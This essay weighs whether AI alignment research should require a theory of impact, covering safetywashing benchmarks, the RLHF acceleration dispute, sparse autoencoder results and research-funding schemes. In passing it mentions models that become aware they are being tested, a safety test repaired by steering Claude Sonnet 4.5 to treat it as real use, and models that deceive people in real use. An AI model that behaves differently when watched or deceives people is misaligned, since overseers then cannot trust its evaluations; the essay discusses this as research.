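These results don't show that any particular project drifted. A researcher who makes a given model more truthful may not have made it more capable, even if truthfulness and capability rise together across different models. Ren and colleagues considered a rule that people should compare safety methods only on the same model, but thought researchers would ignore it once a benchmark became popular. Their case against work on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, is also weaker than their correlations suggest. They found that scores on two sets of hard questions used in that work track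 capability, as one would expect. But oversight experiments use the questions to test whether a less knowledgeable judge can get correct answers out of a more knowledgeable model, and the correlations provide little evidence about that.

The weaker correlations are uncertain too. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.39 or below −0.39 about 5% of the time, so the GCG and BBQ results could be due to chance. Small samples can be misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared across 18 models.

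Later work supports the general warning but complicates the remedy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model's beliefs were correct separately from whether it stated them honestly under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and the tendency to behave safely. So researchers can build safety tests that don't merely measure capability.

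However, a test that doesn't measure capability may not measure safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* and found that many of the safety benchmarks that didn't track capability barely correlated with one another either, except for three tests of jailbreak resistance. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. They also found that the accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. On one of the benchmarks that Wang, Han and colleagues examined, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models.

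*Safetywashing* complicates the case for an impact requirement. For most of the areas they covered, Ren and colleagues listed plausible arguments for and against treating the work as safety research, and concluded that such arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability. They also named grant applications as one cause of mislabelling, because researchers have a reason to describe capabilities research as safety research when a funder is looking for safety work. An impact requirement could therefore produce some of the mislabelling that its defenders want it to prevent. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had proposed written x-risk sheets in 2022, both worked on the study. It recommends that the creators of new safety benchmarks measure and report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

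### Whether training on human feedback sped up AI

The best-known dispute about capabilities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. RLHF made chatbots more obedient and more useful.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, had a theory of impact for it and had been writing about the approach since 2015. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, set the reasoning out roughly as follows:

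1. The simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge its actions and train it on those judgements.
2. Simple versions may eventually fail, because people can't judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a model could behave well until it is too late to correct.
3. Few researchers would work on those failures while they believed that training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway.
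4. Therefore, somebody should make the simple version work, so that others can study how it fails and build better versions.

Critics said that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that imitating good human answers worked nearly as well, that companies would have developed RLHF eventually, and that safety researchers are too few and focus too little on speeding up AI to account for much of its progress. He also argued that holding back useful techniques would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and then to a more abrupt change when they realized their mistake. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

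Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's impact to its convenient format and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become.

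Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and guessed that such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. Habryka replied that money attracted by ChatGPT was perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general intelligence. If the effect grows in proportion, the estimate becomes three to ten weeks.

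OpenAI had released two versions of a model called text-davinci, which allowed something close to an experiment. It trained one on answers that people had rated highly and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference, though a commenter noted that the two versions could have differed in other ways. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. He took it as a sign of what companies would have had to sell without RLHF, but he was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

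Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that developing something sooner or in a different way does matter, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. But his point about timing also counts against him, because if early work on RLHF brought forward research on its failures by a year, it may also have brought forward the commercial benefits by a year.

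Everyone in this dispute had thought about impact. Christiano had a theory, and Habryka recalled arguing for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial products. They disagreed about the size of an effect that neither could have measured in advance. Even so, Christiano warned against treating all work on RLHF as alignment, and wrote that "research should be justified by an argument that it actually helps address important failures".

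### Curiosity as a cause of the danger

In December 2025, Wei Dai responded to Richard Ngo's defence of open-ended curiosity with an argument for asking about impact. Dai agreed that curiosity drives important discoveries, and said it had driven most of his own work. But he thought it had also been the main cause of AI progress until perhaps the last few years, when money and power became the main causes. He was therefore reluctant to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, particularly because he believes that solving the wrong safety problems can hasten deployment. He added that some of his own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good.

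Ngo answered that AI researchers in the first few decades were trying to understand cognition. He thought the field put that aim on hold when it turned to deep learning and massive scaling, because it was optimizing for more legible metrics. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit a theory afterwards, but suggested a way to check his. If he is right, many researchers should have held back from deep learning because it didn't explain how thinking works. He suspected they had, but hadn't looked it up.

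Dai and Ngo could both be right, since curious people may have invented the methods that others later scaled up to improve their scores. If Ngo is right about the scaling, a funder who asks for measurable progress could encourage drift toward capabilities. But Dai's history doesn't show that curious *alignment* researchers do much to advance capabilities. Most people who built modern AI were not trying to make it safe, and alignment funders could not have stopped them by refusing grants.

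### Deference to admired people

Hendrycks made the charge about prestige in the same discussion. After thanking Neel Nanda for openly announcing that his team had changed course, he said the AI safety community should reflect on its "genius worship culture". He meant Chris Olah, whom he called a close friend of the community's inner circle. Hendrycks thought mechanistic interpretability had dominated for years and that its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

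*Safetywashing* describes a more general version of this effect, which it calls "safety by association". When a famous safety researcher or a safety team publishes something, people tend to assume it is safety research, even if the same work would look like ordinary capabilities research had someone else published it.

Hendrycks had at least made his prediction early, since he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field had started from a flawed assumption. But even if he was right about the results, they don't show why people joined the field. He gave no evidence that they had deferred to Olah, and he had been promoting other research directions.

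The DeepMind team thought that many researchers simply enjoy curiosity-driven work, which suggests a different explanation. The team also thought that safety researchers who like empirical science had tended to choose mechanistic interpretability. Researchers could also point to results, including the repair of the safety test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025. Hendrycks might not count the repair, because the DeepMind team itself classed it as using a model's internals to control the model rather than to understand it.

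A funder could test for deference by showing reviewers the same interpretability proposals with and without the names of well-known supporters. If the names raised the scores, that would be evidence of drift toward prestige. Requiring a theory of impact might not correct this drift, because a reviewer who admires someone may also find that person's theory more convincing.

### The sparse autoencoder year

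The DeepMind team gave the clearest example of drift toward irrelevance when it described its own work. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations at any moment as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, people can interpret these patterns. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations accurately with as few patterns as possible.

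In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. It made progress toward these goals, showing that sparse autoencoders still worked on very large models and finding designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of patterns. But the team couldn't say what the remaining reconstruction error meant, or how small it had to be before the tool would be useful. Looking back, the team thought it had made significant tactical errors and had learned little in the first six months or so about whether sparse autoencoders could give researchers a readable account of any activation.

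The team learned more about sparse autoencoders when it used them for a practical task. It had predicted that a probe built on their readable patterns would hold up better on unfamiliar data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple, take little compute and are trained directly on the activations. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

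Other researchers had similar trouble. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders on several tasks that sparse autoencoders had seemed to do well, such as spotting misleading patterns in training data. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they admitted that they had repeatedly been misled by promising results until they looked hard for a good alternative to compare with.

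*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows how misleading a technical score can be. It tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. This can happen if, for example, French and cooking are separate features but most of the French text consists of recipes. A single pattern for French recipes would then reconstruct the data well without isolating either feature.

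The year's work had some value. The DeepMind team still thinks sparse autoencoders are a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, and the tool has helped researchers find a hidden goal in a model. The *Takeaways* post also says that some future version may be useful. The team's complaint was that researchers had invested too much in the tool for what it could do, and it doubted that it could have concluded this with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

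### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth thinks most of the field has drifted toward irrelevance. In a December 2024 postmortem on AI alignment, he compared the field to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He argued that most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not humanity's survival depends on them.

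He explained this mainly by selection. A researcher who starts on one of the hardest problems may have nothing to show after a year, struggle to get funding, and leave or switch to something easier. Those who start on easy problems publish results, get grants, and attract newcomers to the same work. Over time the easy problems come to define the field, even if no individual researcher changes her mind.

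Wentworth assumed that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments. Rohin Shah, who thinks incremental work can substantially reduce risk, would reject that assumption. If the easier problems are useful, selection toward them helps the field. Someone could still test whether this selection happens by following new researchers for several years and recording whether those who began on harder problems changed topic or left more often, and whether lack of money was the reason.

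His account offers little support for requiring a theory of impact. He expected most researchers to have some story about why their own work was an exception, and the process he described could continue even if everyone in the field had written a theory of impact. A funder who wanted to counteract that process would have to keep paying some people who had no results yet.

### A story, or a test of the story

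Sparse autoencoders and RLHF are prominent examples of possible drift, and in both cases the researchers had a theory of impact. These cases are therefore better evidence that alignment research drifts than that asking for a theory prevents it.

The theory of impact for sparse autoencoders was that better reconstruction would make activations readable, and that readable activations would make many other jobs easier. A reviewer in early 2024 would probably have found this convincing. The DeepMind team spent months measuring reconstruction before it learned much about the other steps. It would have helped to name a task on which the tool should soon beat a linear probe, and then to run the comparison. The experience of Kantamneni and colleagues suggests that someone who doesn't want the tool to win should choose the baselines.

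A test would have settled less about RLHF. OpenAI could have measured how much RLHF improved the product by asking users to compare a model trained with it to one trained only on good examples, but it could not have tested how investors and rival companies would respond. Even if Christiano and Habryka had known in advance that RLHF would speed up AI progress by an extra few weeks, they could have disagreed about whether the benefits were worth it.

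Defenders of the requirement can fairly say that a test needs a claim, and that a written theory supplies one, as it now does for the DeepMind team's focused projects. They can also say that the people in both cases cared a great deal about reducing risk, and that researchers who never considered their impact might have drifted further. That seems plausible, but the researchers in both cases had a theory, so these cases can't show what would have happened without one.

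### Defining alignment by the kind of work

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) proposed another way to guard against drift that doesn't require predicting what a project will lead to. He gave three reasons why sorting research by its effects fails. First, important discoveries often prove useful in several fields, and much work done in the name of alignment has advanced capabilities or plausibly will. Second, researchers disagree about which effects are good because they have different views of how hard alignment is. Third, most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, since it improves performance on some narrow task.

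He suggested looking at two features of the work itself. One is whether it concerns a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, or its average behaviour. The other is whether it tries to understand what happens inside the model. Ngo compared most AI researchers to the behaviourist psychologists of the mid-twentieth century, who studied what animals and people did and considered their mental states beyond the reach of science. He thinks psychology made progress when it began to study cognition as well, and expects the same of AI. His table places some familiar kinds of research:

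| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo defined work near the bottom right as alignment research and work near the top left as capabilities research, and acknowledged that the exact placement is subjective. One commenter liked the approach but wanted to ask instead whether a method still works when even one failure is unacceptable, and whether research explains the mechanism behind a result. The commenter also wanted alignment research to study people as well as AI, because people are often confused about what they want.

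A reviewer could apply Ngo's definition to a proposal without guessing how companies will behave in ten years. The definition might also have discouraged people from treating RLHF as a clear case of alignment. But Ngo chose these two features because he expects research that has them to help prevent misalignment, so he has given a theory of impact for a category of work instead of for each project. If he is wrong about the category, every project that fits the definition could still do nothing to reduce risk.

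Ngo's definition offers little protection against irrelevance even if he is right. In its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, the DeepMind team was trying to understand what happens inside a model, and Ngo places mechanistic interpretability next to the bottom-right corner of his table. A reviewer using the table would have had no reason to ask for the comparison with linear probes.

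## Arrangements between full scrutiny and none

After a disappointing year of work on sparse autoencoders, the Google DeepMind team still let its members follow their curiosity, but it set a time limit and asked them to test what they found. Under these rules, a researcher can start without knowing what her work will be good for, though she can't continue that way for long.

Other funders and employers have tried other compromises between requiring a theory of impact for every project and never asking for one. These compromises differ in what someone has to justify and when.

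| Arrangement | How it works | Critique it answers | Critique it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration budget | Researchers may spend a fixed share of time or money without a theory of impact | Nobody can foresee the best discoveries | Researchers may drift toward whatever they enjoy |
| Scheduled revision | Researchers rewrite their theory of impact on set dates | An early theory is mostly guesswork | Each new version can be a rationalization |
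| Staged review | Funders ask for little at first and more at each later step | Strict applications keep odd projects from starting | Slow work looks like failure |
| Funding people | Funders judge a researcher's record or way of working | Good researchers know more than they can write down | Funders favour people who are famous or whom they know |
| Portfolio-level justification | Funders give one theory of impact for a whole group of projects | A single project's benefit is too uncertain to argue for | Funders choose the theory, and can rationalize it |
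| Partial lottery | Reviewers remove weak proposals and draw lots among the rest | Reviewers prefer familiar work, and applicants exaggerate | Unusual proposals may never reach the draw |

### The DeepMind team's rules for exploratory projects

The rules have four steps.

1. *Start in a robustly useful setting.* By this, Google DeepMind's team means a subject that looks worth studying under several theories of impact, so that the project doesn't depend on one of them. Examples include how models reason through long problems and why models in real use sometimes deceive people. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team adds that the researcher should have at least one somewhat plausible story of how the work could help, and keep it in mind.
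2. *Follow curiosity for a fixed period.* The researcher sets the length beforehand and can ignore proxy tasks until the time is up. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, a target that Nanda called aggressive in his talk. Every few days she stops to ask what the main idea is and whether she is lost in a rabbit hole.
3. *Look for a proxy task.* She now tries to show that her finding makes something possible on an objective task. She may choose the task afterwards to suit the finding. It can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect.
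4. *Stop, or extend once.* If she has found no task and still wants to continue, she sets a time limit on the extension and doesn't extend again. After several rounds without a result, she should consider moving to a project that starts from a theory of impact.

The team illustrates the rules with a simplified account of a MATS project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin. They compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, with the base model it came from. The two models mostly predicted the same next word. Their predictions differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over a step. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked reasonably well, so they guessed that it could backtrack but could not identify when to do so.

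To test this, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody could have set that task at the start, because the researchers didn't yet have the hypothesis it tested.

A task chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than one chosen beforehand, since the researcher can look for one she will pass. In another of the team's examples, researchers studying false answers found internal features that seemed to activate when a model recognized a name it knew facts about. By manipulating these features, they could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names or say it didn't know the answer to simple questions. The team conceded that there are many ways to cheat at this task, but found the result interesting because the search that turned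 up the features had nothing to do with refusing to answer. A reviewer can check any such task by asking whether a meaningless finding would also have passed it.

The choice of setting probably excludes more research than the time limit does. The team doesn't consider toy models, very small language models or models built to misbehave to be robustly useful settings, and it wants projects that use them to have a convincing goal and proxy task. Nanda's own work on grokking used a tiny network, so it would have had to meet that higher standard. Research on emergent misalignment would have qualified more easily, since the effect appeared in a commercial model and had an obvious connection to safety. The rules therefore suit people who investigate surprises in current models better than people who want a general theory of how networks learn.

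The limit on extensions is also flexible. In reply to the worry that it was giving up breakthroughs, the team said that people could treat the limit as "check in after two weeks". They could continue if they had ideas or saw signs of progress, as long as they did so deliberately. They could also spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and then two weeks on another. On this reading, a researcher could work on the same problem for a year if she regularly had reason to think she was making progress.

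### Lindsey's looser practice

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic explores for longer and with fewer rules. The team began repairing the safety test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating the test as real use. Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays.

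Lu's team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. It had no objective task until it noticed that the main direction of variation in its data seemed to correspond to the Assistant character. The task was then to push the model strongly in that direction and see whether it resisted jailbreaks better without losing ability. According to the DeepMind team, the project might have gone nowhere if Lu's team had tried to think of proxy tasks from the beginning. A two-week limit with one two-week extension could have ended the project too early.

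The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's looser practice is justified because his team has great research taste and unusual access. His team is among the first to look inside new frontier models and can study private training data, so it has plenty to discover. Taste is hard for an outsider to rely on as a reason, given how little anyone has measured it in experienced researchers. Access is easier to apply to other people. An independent researcher studying a two-year-old model that hundreds of others have examined has less reason to expect a discovery in her second month.

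Both teams support their practice with examples of projects that worked. The examples don't include how many explorations led nowhere, so they can't show whether two weeks is a better limit than two months.

### Spare money and second drafts

An exploration budget applies the same idea to an organization or a grant. The manufacturer 3M has long let technical staff spend 15% of their time on their own projects, and Google had a similar 20% rule. Supporters of these schemes usually cite a famous product such as the Post-it note, but this evidence has the same weakness as Flexner's examples. An alignment funder could let researchers spend part of each grant without explaining why, such as $20,000 of a $200,000 grant.

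Some researchers take this freedom without asking. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH funded the grant but urged him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it instead. By 1984 he had strong evidence that the method worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2007.

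Capecchi took a large personal risk, because he would have lost his funding without good data in time. An exploration budget would have let him pursue the idea openly, though 10% or 20% of the grant might not have been enough. His case is weaker evidence against asking for a theory of impact, because a method for altering chosen genes would clearly be useful, and the reviewers' doubt was about whether the experiment would succeed.

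A budget of this kind is easy to add because it doesn't change the rest of the grant. For the same reason, it does little for a researcher who can't justify her only idea, since she must first win the grant with a different project.

Under scheduled revision, a researcher always has a theory of impact but treats it as provisional. The DeepMind team often recommends a version of this to people early in their careers, in which these researchers choose a tentative proxy task in a robustly useful setting, work on it for a few days, and then reconsider it.

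The team did this with records from the training of Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. Anything the model learned from that training should show up in the records, but it was unclear how they would be useful. Tentative goals included discovering strange behaviour and finding out whether this kind of training makes models aware that someone is testing them. The team found some awareness of testing, along with unexpected signs of frustration, including the model's remark that its trust in reality was fading. The team felt the work was much less productive before they had a goal in mind. That is an impression from one project, but it counts against the idea that even a provisional purpose hinders discovery.

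A researcher may change her theory of impact to fit whatever she has done. If she keeps dated copies of the old versions, a reviewer can at least see whether her plans changed along with the theory. A researcher who has revised her theory six times and decided each time to carry on as before is probably rationalizing.

### Light checks first

Funders can also postpone most of the scrutiny. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report on 21 grants, Oliver Habryka explained why he had recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin to do independent research on forecasting AI. He mainly wanted to give a promising researcher time to find the right place to work, and did not base the grant on his brief assessment of the little he had read of her work. If she asked for more money after six months to continue on her own, he would want to spend much longer evaluating her output and ask how her questions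 related to forecasting progress in AI.

Staged review limits the resources spent on trying a weak project. Whether it also protects good projects depends on how early they show their quality.

Suppose a funder starts 20 projects, of which 2 are promising. An early check keeps 60% of the promising projects and 20% of the rest, so on average 1.2 promising projects and 3.6 others continue. This raises the share of promising projects from 10% to 25%, but the funder loses an average of 0.8 promising projects. If promising work develops slowly and only 20% of it passes the check, an average of 0.4 promising projects continue alongside the same 3.6 others. The share is then 10% again, which the funder could expect from choosing four projects at random.

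The savings can still make up for the losses. Suppose bringing a project to the check costs 1 unit, finishing it costs 9 more, and the funder has 200 units and plenty of similar applicants.

| Arrangement | Projects started | Promising projects finished |
|---|---|---|
| No early check | 20 | 2.0 |
| Check keeps 60% of promising projects | about 63 | 3.8 |
| Check keeps 20% of promising projects | about 71 | 1.4 |

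With these figures, the check is worthwhile if more than about 29% of the promising projects pass it. That seems likely for many experiments on language models, but less likely for agent foundations research.

Reviewers may also be unable to judge the early work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes research that people can judge by whether a number went up, research they can judge by experiments or proofs, and conceptual research, which they can judge mainly by thinking about it. He considers thinking a comparatively weak way to evaluate anything, and says that evaluating some alignment research depends on it. He was writing about research done by AI, but the distinction applies just as well to research done by people. A funder who reviews conceptual work after six months may learn only whether she still agrees with it.

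### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

The best-studied example of active staged review comes from energy research. ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy, pays for technologies too risky for most funders. Its staff can extend, shorten or abandon a project, or change its budget. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that isn't progressing.

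Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to see how often staff modified projects. Staff did so frequently, most often by adjusting the timeline, and they responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that staff had cut back were less likely to produce results in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that a funder that takes big risks at the start can use this kind of management to make its research more productive.

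Their data fit that conclusion but don't prove it. Staff may have been good at spotting weak projects, or the cuts may have reduced what those projects could produce. A defender of slow research would want to know what the abandoned projects would have achieved with more time, but nobody can observe that.

ARPA-E also accepts more uncertainty when it chooses projects. In a separate analysis, Goldstein and Kearney found that its programme directors tended to fund proposals that experts disagreed about, and seemed to prefer ones that reviewers called creative. Projects chosen this way did not perform significantly worse in the short term. If reviewers mark down novel work, a director who can overrule their average score can still fund some of it.

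That authority is also the main objection to copying the agency. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) considered the directors' autonomy important but warned that it didn't guarantee success. A director who can end a project at will has even more power over researchers than a funder who only decides whether to start it. ARPA-E's directors can at least measure how much energy a battery stores, whereas an alignment funder would often have to rely on her own view of the danger.

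### Long-term support for people

Researchers who expect an early check may also avoid risky projects, leaving fewer promising ones to find. In the economist Gustavo Manso's model of this problem, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give useful feedback along the way. It helps if the funder can promise not to end the work after poor early results, even when ending it would make sense by then. ARPA-E's managers make no such promise and remain free to end projects early.

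The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, comes close to what Manso recommends. It says it funds "people, not projects", and it appoints established biologists for five years, typically renewing them at least once. They can drop an idea that isn't working and start another without permission. The first review is fairly lenient, and those who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support. Ordinary NIH grants pay for a specified project over three to five years, and reviewers often want substantial preliminary evidence before approving one.

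In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI group before its appointment, and compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that the HHMI programme increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators' work also used more novel keywords and moved further from their earlier subjects.

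Azoulay and colleagues also found 35% more flops, which they defined as papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. They took this as a sign that HHMI investigators took more risks. But if the total number of papers rose by 39%, flops hardly changed as a share of the total. The number of top papers rose much more than total output, so that increase better supports their main conclusion.

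The comparison has other limits. HHMI chose its investigators, and it may have noticed promise that didn't show up in their records. The group was also small. An early version of the study had 73 investigators and 393 prize winners, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009). HHMI investigators may have had more money, and their new status may have attracted citations and talented students. Azoulay and colleagues tried to account for these explanations. The programme also combined long awards, freedom and detailed feedback, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

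For alignment funders, the study's largest limitation is that it measures citations rather than reduced risk. It suggests that good scientists do more influential work when nobody holds them to a plan, but it can't show that they would keep working on the problem the funder cares about. Five years is also a long time to wait for a lenient review if very capable AI could arrive in two to five years.

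### Habryka's grant to Alex Turner

Most people who apply for alignment grants don't have a record like an HHMI investigator's, but a funder can still judge how they work. In the same 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science who was working on impact measures. These are meant to limit an AI's side effects, so that a machine told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone.

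Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, but he recommended the grant because he admired Turner's approach to the field. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks, started on open problems before he had finished preparing, asked for criticism early and written up his ideas clearly. Habryka asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of that process and not of the research direction.

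But the grant also relied on favourable judgements of the research direction, though not Habryka's own. He had spoken to other alignment researchers who were excited about impact measures, and said he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not so much money, without them. He worried that the work might otherwise draw attention away from better approaches. Carlsmith observes that most real evaluation mixes judgements of the work with judgements of the process behind it, as happened with this grant.

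Turner's response supports Habryka's view of him. On his website, TurnTrout, he quoted Habryka's doubts and asked the reasons for them. He then spent five minutes listing reasons for pessimism about his own research that he agreed with or found reasonable. For example, competition might push developers to abandon a safety measure that slowed their systems down, and a complete solution might still not help anyone give an AI the right goals. He later moved on from impact measures and co-wrote an early paper on steering language models by adding vectors to their activations, a technique closely related to one Lindsey's team used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A funder who had insisted on a convincing theory of impact for impact measures might have turned him away.

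One grant can't show how often this works, and judging people can lead to favouritism. In the same round, Habryka recommended $20,000 for someone who lived in his group house, although he had seen no externally verifiable evidence that clearly showed the person's competence. He disclosed both facts, said they made him hesitate, and relied partly on a strong recommendation from another researcher. An equally able stranger would have had no such recommendation and might have needed a written theory of impact to get Habryka's attention.

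### One theory for twenty projects

Justifying a portfolio as a whole helps when each project will probably fail. Suppose a funder pays for 20 exploratory projects, each with a 5% chance of an important discovery. No applicant can honestly promise much, but if the projects are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and the funder can defend that figure to her donors.

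She can also learn whether her estimate was right, which she could hardly do from one project. If all 20 fail, she should not be very surprised, because that would happen 36% of the time even if her estimate was right. If 60 fail in a row, either her estimate was too high or she has had bad luck that happens only about 5% of the time. She could decide in advance to stop after 60 failures. As with Nanda's 19 theories of impact, the calculation is less useful if the projects share an assumption.

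Open Philanthropy's 2025 call partly took this approach, but doing so gave the funder's own theory more influence. A portfolio can correct the crowding that Kitcher described only if the funder deliberately spreads its money.

It is hard to decide how widely to spread funding. In 2019 Habryka considered MIRI one of the best groups in the field but recommended only $50,000 for it, because its finances were already sound. He expected a few projects to do far more good than the others, which is a reason to keep funding the best ones, but he had trouble telling which those were, which is a reason to fund many and find out. He wrote that he was confused about the question and would think more about it before the next round.

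### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject clearly weak proposals and the funder picks at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lots for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas, and the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots when its reviewers couldn't choose between proposals.

A lottery among finalists loses more value the better reviewers could have ranked them. Suppose a funder can afford a quarter of her applications, and reviewers' scores have a correlation of r with the projects' true value. If values and scores follow a bell curve, choosing the top quarter by score gives projects that are 1.27r standard deviations better than average. Drawing lots among the top half gives 0.80r. The lottery therefore lowers the average value of funded projects by about a quarter of a standard deviation if r is 0.5, but only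 a twentieth if r is 0.1. The correlation may well be nearer 0.1 when reviewers are guessing which agenda will prevent a catastrophe.

Under a lottery, applicants gain nothing by exaggerating once they have cleared the bar, and funders can't pick the finalists whose opinions flatter them. Reviewers can also stop arguing about tiny differences. But a lottery helps a strange project only if reviewers let it through the first stage. If that stage requires a legible theory of impact, the researcher with the glitch token will still be eliminated before the draw.

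A lottery also gives funders a fair comparison group, which the studies of impact statements lacked. Applicants who lose the draw should resemble those who win, so a funder who follows both groups can estimate the effect of her grants. She could use a second draw to decide which winners must write a theory of impact before they start, and then ask reviewers to judge the work without telling them who had to write one.
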